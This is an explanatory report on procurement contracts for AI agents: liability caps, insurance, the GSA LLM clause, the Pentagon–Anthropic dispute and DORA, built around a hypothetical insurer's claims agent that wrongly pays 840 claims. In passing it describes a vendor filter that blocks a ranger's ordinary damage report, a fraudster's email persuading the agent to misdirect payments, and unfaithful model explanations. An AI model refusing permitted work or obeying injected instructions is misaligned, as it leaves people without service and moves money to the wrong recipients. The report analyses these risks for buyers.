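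The customer must also claim the credit by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident and include logs of the failed requests. AWS normally applies the credit to future bills rather than paying cash. Unless the main agreement provides otherwise, the credit is the customer's only remedy for "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide the service. A vendor might argue that this wording also rules out a claim for Saturday's payments. The insurer would reply that the vendor did provide the service, but badly. It would be cheaper to settle the point in the contract by stating that credits are the only remedy for downtime and do not limit other claims.

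A poor overall uptime figure does not by itself entitle customers to money. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* reports that Microsoft 365 was available for 99.526% of the first quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the site began keeping records in 2013. That is about ten hours of downtime, but the figure did not oblige Microsoft to pay out under its service level agreement.

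Vendors sometimes promise more than availability. An appendix to Microsoft's service level agreement for online services contains commitments on blocking viruses, catching spam and avoiding false alarms. Like an agent, a spam filter judges messages from strangers, some of whom are trying to fool it. Spam is easier to define than a wrongly paid claim, and a missed spam message usually does less harm. Still, the appendix shows that a large vendor can set a service level for how well software makes decisions, as well as for whether it is running.

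### Claims by other people

All three companies will defend a customer if a third party alleges that the service, or in most cases its output, infringes intellectual property. AWS and OpenAI exempt their indemnities for output from any liability cap, and Anthropic exempts its indemnity too. These promises are more valuable to an advertising agency that publishes a model's pictures than to the insurer, whose claims agent mostly produces payments and short emails that are unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright. The insurer is more likely to face a policyholder whose claim the agent wrongly refused, or whose medical details it sent to a stranger, and the indemnities cover neither.

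Even the intellectual property indemnity may be weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms exclude claims that arise from combining the output with other companies' technology or from the customer's own data. An agent combines a model with other systems and data, so the vendor would have more grounds to decline a claim.

Customers also indemnify vendors. AWS's main agreement requires the customer to defend AWS against any third-party claim about the customer's use of the services. If the policyholder with the refused claim sued AWS as well as the insurer, the insurer would have to pay for both defences, and AWS's cap would not limit that cost. OpenAI and Anthropic require narrower indemnities, mainly for prohibited uses and for claims about the customer's data or applications. Mayer Brown notes that AI providers' own indemnities are usually narrow and carry many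 conditions. It advises the parties to decide who will bear or insure the buyer's likely losses that those indemnities don't cover.

### How a liability cap works

A liability cap applies only after the buyer has shown that the vendor broke a promise and caused a loss. Even then, all three agreements exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost customers. The $168,000 that left the insurer's account looks like a direct loss. The cost of investigating 840 payments could be argued either way, and the business the insurer loses after bad publicity is almost certainly indirect. A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by listing in the contract the losses that both sides agree to treat as direct, starting with money the agent pays to the wrong person.

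The cap applies to whatever remains. After a full year, the insurer has paid $360,000 in fees. The agent pays out $24,000 an hour at full speed, so 15 hours of wrong payments would reach the cap. If the fault began at six on Friday evening and nobody noticed until eight on Monday morning, the agent would pay out nearly $1.5 million, and the cap would cover less than a quarter of it.

The cap is lowest at the start of the contract, when neither side has much experience with the agent. If the agent fails in the second month, after the insurer has paid one invoice, the cap is $30,000. The insurer could ask for a fixed minimum, or for a cap based on all fees due over the first year, paid or not.

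Buyers get even less protection for beta services, or test versions. Anthropic limits its liability for these to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. The claims agent would pay out $1,000 in two and a half minutes. Anthropic's self-hosted arrangement, which gives a buyer the most control, is in beta, so the buyer can recover the least from the vendor if something fails, unless the two sides agree otherwise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement accepts no liability for beta services.

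Most caps have carve-outs, which are kinds of liability the cap does not limit. OpenAI's carve-outs are gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's bills. A "super cap" is a compromise that sets a second, higher limit for a named kind of loss, often a data breach. Suppose a breach costs the insurer $2 million in legal fees, letters to policyholders and credit monitoring. The ordinary cap would limit its recovery to $360,000, while a super cap of five times the annual fee would allow $1.8 million.

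OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a weaker exception for security. If OpenAI fails to follow its security measures, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the total still cannot exceed 12 months' fees, which would be $360,000 for the insurer.

Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the agent to send money to the wrong account. The vendor may have followed every security measure it promised, so a super cap that applies only to breaches of those measures would not be triggered. The insurer would do better with a trigger based on what happened, such as a payment above a limit that the vendor's software was supposed to enforce. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by the US law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a similar gap in software contracts generally, which usually cover data breaches and intellectual property but not an agent that exceeds its authority or transfers money to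 the wrong recipient.

### The vendor's case for caps, and the buyer's reply

A vendor can make a reasonable case for caps. If it keeps a profit of $6,000 from the insurer's monthly fee of $30,000, refunding Saturday's $168,000 would wipe out 28 months of profit from that customer. The size of the loss also depends on the insurer's choices to let the agent pay claims without review and to set no daily limit. Strangers write the emails that the agent reads, and no vendor can test every email in advance.

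One fault can also hit many customers on the same day. A car insurer can survive paying for a crash because most of its customers don't crash on the same day. But if a model update causes the agent to overpay, forty insurers could each lose $168,000 on the same Saturday, a total of $6.7 million. The vendor may have little chance of recovering this from its own supplier. If it pays $10,000 a month per customer for the underlying model, a supplier's cap of 12 months' fees would return at most $120,000 per customer. A vendor that accepts unlimited liability may go bankrupt, and its customers would then recover little and lose the service.

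Full compensation could also make a buyer careless. If the vendor had to refund every mistaken payment, the insurer would have less reason to set a daily limit, even though the limit would cost it almost nothing and prevent most of the loss.

The buyer can reply that these arguments justify a limit on the vendor's total liability, but not the same low limit for every kind of failure. The vendor controls whether its stop function works, even though it cannot control what strangers write. The insurer could accept the ordinary cap for payments made before it asks the vendor to stop the agent, and ask for a much higher cap for payments made after the agreed deadline. If the insurer also limits daily payments to $20,000 in its own systems, the vendor can estimate its worst case and price it, so it has more reason to accept the higher cap.

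### Buying the work instead of the software

Faegre Drinker proposes a larger change. The firm argues that most vendors sell agents under contracts written for software subscriptions, in which the vendor promises that the software will be available and the customer takes responsibility for using it. That made sense for chatbots, whose users knew they had to check the answers. But buyers pay for agents so that people do not have to check each step, and they have little reason to trust an agent whose vendor will not take responsibility for the results.

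Faegre Drinker compares an agent to an outsourcing company, which does part of a client's work and answers for its staff through warranties, indemnities and service levels. For example, insurers already hire outside firms to handle claims. Under the firm's proposal, the vendor would sell claims handling as a service and use its agent to do the work. The contract would set targets for speed, quality and volume, and keeping the software available would be the vendor's own concern. If a vendor refuses that role, the firm suggests keeping the subscription contract and adding performance measures, such as error rates and turnaround times. It also wants buyers to be able to audit the agent in detail and monitor it in real time. It notes that subscription contracts typically let the vendor audit the customer but not the other way round.

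The article gives a law firm's view of the market and gives no count of how many contracts follow the pattern it describes. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS closely fit this pattern. Large buyers may get better terms in contracts they negotiate privately.

An example shows why vendors hesitate. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, worth $2 million, and the vendor agrees to refund wrong payments above 0.5% of that value. If 1% of the money goes to the wrong people, the vendor owes $10,000, a third of its $30,000 fee. If 2% does, it owes the whole fee. The vendor would have to charge more to take on this risk, and the insurer would have to decide whether the increase was less than the losses it would otherwise expect to bear.

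The parties would also have to agree on what counts as the vendor's mistake. If the insurer's database lists a lapsed policy as active, the vendor should not have to refund the payment. Mayer Brown expects vendors to ask for relief when the client fails to do its part, and recommends granting it only if the vendor reports the problem promptly, carries on with unaffected work, and investigates whether the client's failure caused the missed target. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of payments each month, so that neither side judges its own work.

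If the parties cannot agree on a measure of accuracy, Faegre Drinker suggests comparing costs before and after the agent is deployed and basing part of the vendor's pay on the savings. The calculation should include the time people spend reviewing the agent's work. If the agent saves the insurer $50,000 a month in staff time, but checking its payments costs $15,000 and the vendor charges $30,000, the insurer is $5,000 better off. This method does not address accuracy, as the firm concedes, so an agent that approved every claim would look very efficient.

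Outsourcing also gives the vendor more control over the agent. A vendor that is responsible for results will want to write the instructions and decide which claims go to a person. Mayer Brown describes outsourcing a function as giving up some control in return for the provider's skills and commitments. This arrangement may suit a small insurer with no AI staff. An insurer that wants to set its own rules for paying claims may prefer the subscription, with better terms for the parts only the vendor controls.

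### Insurance for agent failures

Insurance can pay for some of the losses above a vendor's liability cap, but ordinary business policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broader version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and offences such as libel when generative AI causes them. A narrower version removes cover only for offences such as libel. Each insurer chooses whether to add an exclusion, so a business needs to check its policy at every renewal.

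These exclusions would make little difference to the Saturday failure, because general liability policies do not normally reimburse a company for money it paid out by mistake. A crime policy might cover the loss if fraud was involved, but some crime policies cover a deceptive email only if it fooled an employee, and in this case it fooled a program. Professional liability insurance mostly covers claims by other people, so it could help with the wrongly refused policyholder but not with the 840 payments. The insurer should ask its broker about both cases before the agent starts work and get the answers in writing.

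Some companies sell insurance for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines cover for agents with audits against a standard it helped write. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected. Under a policy of that kind, if the assessment found that an agent wrongly paid 1% of claims, an insurance company using the agent would still bear those losses and could recover money only if the agent got worse.

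A buyer can also require the vendor to carry insurance and show proof of it, but all of the vendor's customers may have to share the amount on the certificate. If the vendor has $5 million of cover and the same fault hits forty insurers among its customers, each would get $125,000 towards its loss of $168,000.

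## Contract clauses written by public buyers

The insurer has to negotiate each change to a vendor's standard terms, and a vendor with thousands of customers may refuse to negotiate at all. A national government is a large enough customer to write its own terms. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has done this in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause has been mandatory since 19 October 2026 in new GSA contracts for AI systems built on large language models (LLMs).

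GSA published two earlier drafts, and much of the commentary still describes one of them. A city that copies wording from an article written in the spring may adopt terms that GSA has since dropped.

### Two drafts and a final text

On 6 March, GSA (2026) released the first draft of a clause for all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Contractors had two weeks to comment, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated terms. After industry objected, GSA postponed the change and extended the comment period to 3 April.

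The second draft, which GSA (2026) published on 17 June, covered only LLM systems and concentrated on protecting data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the main changes from the March draft. GSA pulled back from a licence for the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and it replaced a ban on AI components from foreign entities with a preference for models that US companies develop and run.

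At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a whole class of contracts before it finishes a formal rule. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that carries these deviations, allows contracting offices to use new wording immediately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion, and that it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes the formal rule. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

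### What the clause covers and overrides

GSA's final AI contract clause lists agentic systems, along with chatbots, assistants and document tools that use an LLM. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies if the LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause is automatically removed from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems.

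If a federal parks agency rents the insurer's claims agent to settle visitors' small claims, such as those for dents its trucks have left in parked cars, the clause applies because the visitors' emails go into the model. The clause would also apply to an assistant inside the agency's word processor, but a contracting officer would have to amend the software contract if it predates the clause.

Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or by using a website. An official who clicks "accept" on a new feature therefore can't waive the clause's guarantees. The vendor's terms may still govern subjects the clause doesn't cover.

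### Who may use and see government data

GSA mainly wants to control what vendors do with the information that agencies put into a model. Alston & Bird explain that the June draft defined government data as everything the government submitted to the LLM and everything the LLM generated for it under the contract. The final text excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the outputs. This is reasonable for a server's temperature readings, but a vendor might argue that the exclusion also covers records of which tools an agent called. An agency that wants those records should name them in its own order.

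The final text also introduces "government usage context", which covers records that exist only because the government used the LLM and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records may qualify together even if no single one does. For example, a year of claims for dented cars, sorted by place and date, could show an outsider where the parks agency sends its patrols, even though a single claim would reveal nothing.

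Human access to government data was harder to settle. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the March draft's limits on human review of this data. Vendors can reasonably object to a strict limit, because their staff sometimes read flagged conversations to investigate misuse. The final clause allows companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The vendor must also report when human reviewers had access, if its system records this. The parks agency could then check whether the access was necessary, but only after someone had read the data.

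When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, unless it has written instructions to do otherwise. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this includes fine-tuned model weights, search indexes, caches and backups. The vendor must also document the deletion. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of that record before signing, so that it covers more than the uploaded files.

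### Notices of violations and changes

The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This would cover a vendor that let the wrong people read government data. It probably would not cover a fault that made the parks agency's agent approve every claim it read, because an agent can pay the wrong people without breaking any rule about data. Even if it did, an agent making 120 payments an hour could send out $1.7 million before the notice was due, so the notice would help in finding out what happened but would come too late to limit the loss.

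A separate notice covers changes in how the system behaves. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate. It must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and the harm it found. Zava notes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem, so the notice does not give advance warning. Suppose the vendor updates the agent on 1 March and finds on 20 March that the new version approves more doubtful claims. It can meet the deadline by notifying the parks agency on 27 March, after the agency has relied on the worse version for almost four weeks. A vendor that rarely tests its own updates may never identify the problem, in which case the seven days never begin.

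The GSA notice is still worth copying because it applies even when a model keeps its name and only its behaviour changes, which a buyer would struggle to detect without help. Standard terms deal mainly with changes that a customer can see, such as a new price or the retirement of a named model.

If the contractor plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government side-by-side access to the old and new versions for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has a weaker duty: it must pass on the notice it receives within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. This allows for vendors like the parks agency's, which cannot keep a rented model running after its supplier shuts it down.

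### Testing, suspension and an agent's actions

The government may run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft let the government test without warning and without revealing its benchmarks in advance. There was a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since a vendor that knew them could tune its system to them. Under the final text, the government can test the system as deployed and configured for its own users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this.

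Such a test covers an agent's tools and memory as well as its model. Unlike a chatbot, however, the parks agency's working agent may pay a hundred invented claims sent to test it. The agency would need a dummy bank account or a test copy of its payment system before it could safely use its right to test.

The government can also suspend its use of the LLM "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only for performance problems, and only until the contractor had dealt with them. The final version is simpler to use for an official who is worried but has no proof of a problem yet.

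The government's right to order a stop is nearly enough for a chatbot, which does nothing once people stop typing, but an agent keeps working until someone stops it. The clause sets no deadline for the vendor to carry out the order. If the vendor takes an hour, the parks agency's agent can make another 120 payments. Since the government may choose what it tests, the parks agency could partly make up for the missing deadline by including a stop order in its tests and timing the response, although a slow result would not by itself put the vendor in breach.

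The clause also sets no limits on what an agent may do, such as a spending ceiling, a list of permitted tools or a requirement that a person approve large payments. GSA could hardly have chosen one spending ceiling for every federal agency, and a ceiling would be irrelevant to a tool that summarises documents. Each agency therefore has to write such limits into its own order, and an official who assumes that the standard clause already covers AI agents may leave them out.

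The clause partly covers records of an agent's actions. Zava describes a requirement for a summary of the intermediate actions, the model used, and the sources retrieved. Agencies must be able to collect this summary through a documented software interface, so the parks agency could copy it to its own storage every night. The text includes the caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This is sensible because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

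However, the vendor only has to summarise what its system already records. If the agent's software doesn't store which version of a claim file the agent read, the vendor can leave that out. A summary is also less useful to an auditor than a full log of every tool call with its time, inputs and result. If the system lacks a required capability when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer a temporary substitute. Zava suggests pulling one summary during a pilot and checking what is missing, which would cost the parks agency very little.

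### Which suppliers the duties reach

A federal contract for an agent may involve a reseller, the agent's vendor, a model company and a cloud company. The June draft sorted these suppliers by role. Holland & Knight (2026) describes four flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with definitions taken from a framework by the US standards institute NIST.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that this alarmed companies that work with open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the parks agency's vendor runs such a model on its own servers. The model's publisher has no contract with the government and never receives the visitors' emails, so it could neither sign the terms nor comply with them. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut open models out of federal contracts. Its chief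 external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

The final version drops the four roles and assigns duties according to who handles the data. It defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data under the contract. If the vendor rents a model that runs in the model company's cloud, that company receives the visitors' emails, so the duties apply to it too. A model's publisher has none of these duties when the vendor downloads the model and runs it itself.

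GSA made a narrower exception to the rules on foreign control. A contractor doesn't have to pass these rules down for a "fully open" model, which is one whose publisher has released its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Many well-known downloadable models don't qualify because their developers release the weights but keep the training data private.

The main contractor remains responsible to the government for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and document this with signed terms, written assurances and records of its checks. These documents prove that a supplier made a promise, but they give the main contractor no way to see whether the supplier is keeping it. A small reseller may also find that a large model company will not sign.

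GSA's final clause also caps what a contractor may have to pay towards decommissioning, or taking the system out of service, if the government ends the contract because the contractor failed to perform. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order. On an order worth $360,000, the amount the insurer pays in a year, it would be $90,000. The cap applies only to decommissioning costs, so it does not apply to a claim for money that an agent sent to the wrong people.

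### What the objections changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. It says it took the feedback into account, but it does not plan to publish a line-by-line list of changes, so readers usually have to infer whether a comment led to a revision from how similar the two are.

| Objection | Who raised it | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down would bind publishers of open models who never see government data | Nvidia and the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association | Duties reach only subcontractors that handle government data |
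| The definition of protected data needs a practical test | Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University | A new definition of "government usage context" that closely resembles her proposal |
| "Unbiased AI principles" are too vague | Four civil-society groups, and contractors | The term has mostly gone, but the government can still test for ideological content |
| Contractors cannot make their suppliers disclose intermediate steps | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | The summary covers only what the system performs and records |
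| A platform company cannot answer for another company's model | Palantir | The main contractor remains responsible |
| GSA should withdraw the rule | Palantir | GSA went ahead |

Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models but declined to comment on the final version. Tillipman had the clearest influence. At a listening session in July, she proposed asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records combined. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found nearly the same questions in the final definition. Tillipman welcomed the definition and the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles, which she called technically and contractually unworkable.

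GSA did not adopt some other requests. BSA, which represents business-software companies, wanted to exempt companies that provide an LLM service unless they build and run a custom system for the government. That would have exempted most vendors of hosted agents, which have the most control over the runtime. PSC (2026), the contractors' association in the table, asked for a phased timetable, but GSA made the clause mandatory about three weeks after issuing it.

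Contractors' strongest complaint was that they "can only be responsible for matters within their control", as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA. Mayer Brown applies the same principle to private contracts. It also supports part of Palantir's case, since a platform company cannot retrain another firm's model. But the platform company chose the model and can replace it, while the parks agency may not know which model it is using. It therefore seems fair to hold the main contractor responsible for its choice of supplier, but not for every output of that supplier's model.

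Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that officials could reject a vendor over "unsolicited ideological content" without anyone knowing what the phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left a little room for political pressure, but much less than the drafts had. These concerns also matter to vendors of AI agents, who can't design a product to meet a test with no clear standard.

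### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The March draft appeared one week after the US government broke with Anthropic over a related question, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) gives as background. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's models under a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

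Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use. They objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations went ahead. Congress, the courts and military policy already limit what the department may do, and officials did not want to negotiate with a company in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance.

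On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued in March.

In court, the government's lawyers also claimed that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. Anthropic answered that it could do neither, because the model ran inside secure government systems that its staff could not reach. If Anthropic is right, the dispute over sabotage concerned a power that it did not have in this case, although the vendor of an ordinary hosted agent does.

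OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. These conditions let it keep more practical control over what the models did. Critics doubted that the legal wording would prevent surveillance, and OpenAI soon added more explicit language on that point.

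Anthropic won a partial, provisional victory in court. In late March a federal judge in California blocked the president's order and one version of the supply-chain designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, issued under a different law, while it considered the case. As of April, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use its products. Neither decision settled who should set limits on a model the government has bought.

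The same question comes up in civilian work. The parks agency's vendor may have a filter that refuses messages about violence, and it could block a ranger's report that a visitor smashed a window with an axe. The agency never asked for that limit and would lose time finding out why the claim had stalled. But a vendor has a legitimate interest in refusing work it considers dangerous, and it may know more than the buyer about where its model fails. The contract can at least list the uses the vendor will refuse, require notice before the vendor adds to the list, and require that refused cases go to a person.

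### Templates for smaller public bodies

The city that uses an agent to settle pothole claims can use contract wording that other public bodies have written, even though it cannot issue a regulation.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. A group of procurement specialists published the current text in March 2025, building on clauses the City of Amsterdam had developed. The full version follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act, including automatic logging and human oversight, so it covers a system's behaviour more directly than GSA's clause does. But the clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to its own contract. They leave out payment and liability, so the city could not use them to determine who pays for a wrongly settled claim.

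Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that distinguish between suppliers that use AI while doing other work and suppliers that sell the government an AI system. A small buyer can easily overlook the first case. If the city hires an ordinary claims-handling firm and the firm starts using an agent without saying so, the city has the same problems as if it had bought the agent itself. A clause requiring the firm to disclose its use of AI and ask permission would at least give the city a chance to respond.

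The GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José started in 2023, has hundreds of members, mostly local American public bodies. It offers a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to describe their systems, including training data and known limitations. These are probably the most practical documents for the city, because a small legal team can use them with little adaptation and vendors increasingly get the same questions from several customers. The fact sheet can become outdated as the product changes, so the agreement should require the vendor to update it.

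American cities can also buy some technology through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, but GSA's clause may not fully protect them because GSA wrote it for federal data and a federal contracting officer. A city would need to ask the vendor to extend the same promises to the city's own data and officials.

A small public body is most likely to get terms that cost the vendor little, such as a copy of the agent's history or the change notices that the vendor already sends to federal customers. A promise to suspend the agent within five minutes may require overnight staff, and one city's order may not pay for them. Several cities buying together could share that cost and would be harder to turn away.

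## What financial regulators and EU law require of buyers

Financial law already makes banks and insurers ask vendors for much the same terms, so they don't need to form a buying group. The law rests on a long-standing supervisory principle that a regulated firm remains responsible for any function it outsources. If a vendor's agent pays the wrong claims, the supervisor holds the insurer to account, even though the software belongs to someone else.

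The supervisor usually has no direct power over the vendor, so the law places requirements on the buyer. It lists promises that an insurer must get in writing, and an insurer that cannot get them is not supposed to sign. This can help the insurer negotiate, because a vendor that could easily refuse an optional audit right has to give up financial firms as customers if it refuses a required one.

If the insurer is licensed in an EU country, the law that matters most to it is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. OpenAI's standard terms likewise leave the customer responsible for what an agent does, but DORA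 also requires the customer to obtain certain powers over the service.

### Which agents DORA covers

DORA applies to contracts for ICT (information and communications technology) services. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* reprints the definition, which includes digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted agent that the insurer rents by the month clearly meets this definition.

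Stricter rules apply if the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial law.

The word "defective" is important for agents because they can malfunction without an outage. The Saturday on which the claims agent approved every claim suggests that it is critical, though a manager who thought only about outages might decide otherwise. The test also applies to the function, not the software. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, gives claims handling as an example of a critical or important function in its guidance, so the insurer should expect the stricter rules to apply.

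An agent that drafts job advertisements would probably not need the stricter terms. An agent that only summarises claims for a human decision-maker is harder to classify, since a bad summary can lead that person to refuse a valid claim. A contract can also come to need the stricter terms years after the insurer signed it, for example if the supplier of its customer-records software adds an agent that settles claims.

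### What the contract must contain

Under Article 28, the insurer must keep a register of all its ICT contracts, marking those that support critical or important functions, and make the register available to its supervisor. It must also tell the supervisor about any planned contract for such functions. Before signing, it must check the vendor, assess the risks and consider under Article 29 whether it would become too dependent on a supplier that is hard to replace.

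Article 30 then sets the minimum terms. The table gives the ones most relevant to an agent.

| Required term | Which contracts | What it could mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the service, and whether the vendor may subcontract critical parts | All | The contract covers the agent's tools and says whether another company may supply the model |
| Places where the vendor provides the service and processes data, with notice of changes | All | The insurer knows which countries its policyholders' emails go to |
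| Return of data if the vendor fails or the contract ends | All | The insurer gets its data back in a usable format |
| Help during an incident, free or at a price fixed in advance | All | The vendor's engineers help to trace the 840 payments |
| Service levels | All; critical services need precise targets | The two sides could add a time limit for suspending the agent |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Critical | The vendor warns that its model supplier is in trouble |
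| Tested contingency plans and security measures | Critical | The vendor shows how it would restore the agent safely |
| Access, inspection and audit, for the insurer and its supervisor | Critical | An auditor can ask for the records behind the carpet payment |
| An exit strategy with a transition period | Critical | The vendor keeps working while the insurer moves its claims elsewhere |

The audit right is much stronger than anything in the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic or AWS. DORA calls for "unrestricted" access, though the parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers. How to audit an agent under this right and how to make an exit plan work are separate problems.

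The contract must also be a single written document that includes the service levels, according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*. Standard terms spread over several web pages are hard to reconcile with this requirement, so the insurer would do well to have the vendor put the whole agreement into one dated file.

Article 30 leaves out some of what the insurer most needs. It doesn't mention liability caps, so a vendor can agree to every required term and still limit what it owes to 12 months' fees. It requires precise targets for critical services but doesn't specify which functions they should measure. DORA was written mainly to deal with services that stop working, and a hurried reviewer could accept a contract that has a 99.9% availability target but no deadline for stopping the agent.

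DORA's nearest equivalent to a stop function is Article 9, which requires financial firms, here the buyers, to design their network connections so that they can be cut instantly to keep problems from spreading. The insurer could meet this duty partly by making sure its own staff can disconnect the agent from the payment system, which doesn't require a promise from the vendor.

### Suppliers behind the vendor

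Article 29 also requires the insurer to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors, such as a model company and its cloud provider, would prevent it from monitoring the service. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on model developers even when they contract with a different software supplier.

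More detailed EU rules on subcontracting took effect in July 2025. For services that support critical or important functions, the vendor must tell the insurer in advance about material changes to its subcontractors. The insurer can object, and it can terminate the contract if the vendor goes ahead anyway. The insurer could therefore object if the vendor wanted to replace one model company with another. But it might not be told about a new model from the same company, because the subcontractor hasn't changed, so it would still want separate notice of model changes.

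The EU's financial authorities had also drafted a duty for firms to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it as going beyond what DORA allowed. The rejection spares small insurers monitoring they could hardly do, but leaves them relying on the vendor to describe its own suppliers accurately.

### The clocks after an incident

DORA requires firms to report "major" incidents to their supervisor in three steps. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a joint publication by the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, gives the deadlines:

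- The first notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it.
- An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification.
- A final report, with the root cause, is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

The Saturday failure would probably count as a major incident. An incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses two of several thresholds. One is a cost above €100,000, and the insurer lost about €150,000. Another is affecting more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions. If the agent normally makes 10,000 payments a month, or about 333 a day, that threshold is about 33 payments, and the agent made 840 wrong ones.

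It would be risky for a firm to argue that an agent's bad judgement is not an "ICT-related incident" on the grounds that the legal definition refers to the security of network and information systems. Firms don't limit their reports to attacks. Half of the major incidents in 2025 came from system failures or malfunctions, and only 10% were cybersecurity incidents.

If the insurer notices the payments at four on Saturday afternoon and classifies the incident as major at six, the first notification would be due at ten that evening. Most insurers, unlike banks, may wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend. The insurer could therefore notify its supervisor at noon on Monday, and the intermediate report would be due by noon on Thursday.

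The insurer can count the payments in its own records, so it can probably write the first report without the vendor's help. The final report is harder because the evidence for the root cause is in the vendor's cloud. DORA sets no reporting deadline for the vendor unless the vendor is also a financial firm. If the vendor finds the fault on Saturday but doesn't tell the insurer until Wednesday, the insurer may not breach its own deadline, since it didn't know about the fault, but the agent could keep making payments in the meantime. The contract should require the vendor to report faults within a few hours, not the 72 hours that GSA allows for reporting breaches of its clause.

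DORA's reporting rules allow a supplier, under certain conditions, to submit one combined report for all the financial firms affected by a fault. If the same fault hit forty insurers, their supervisors could use the report to see a pattern that each insurer would miss, but only after the money had been lost.
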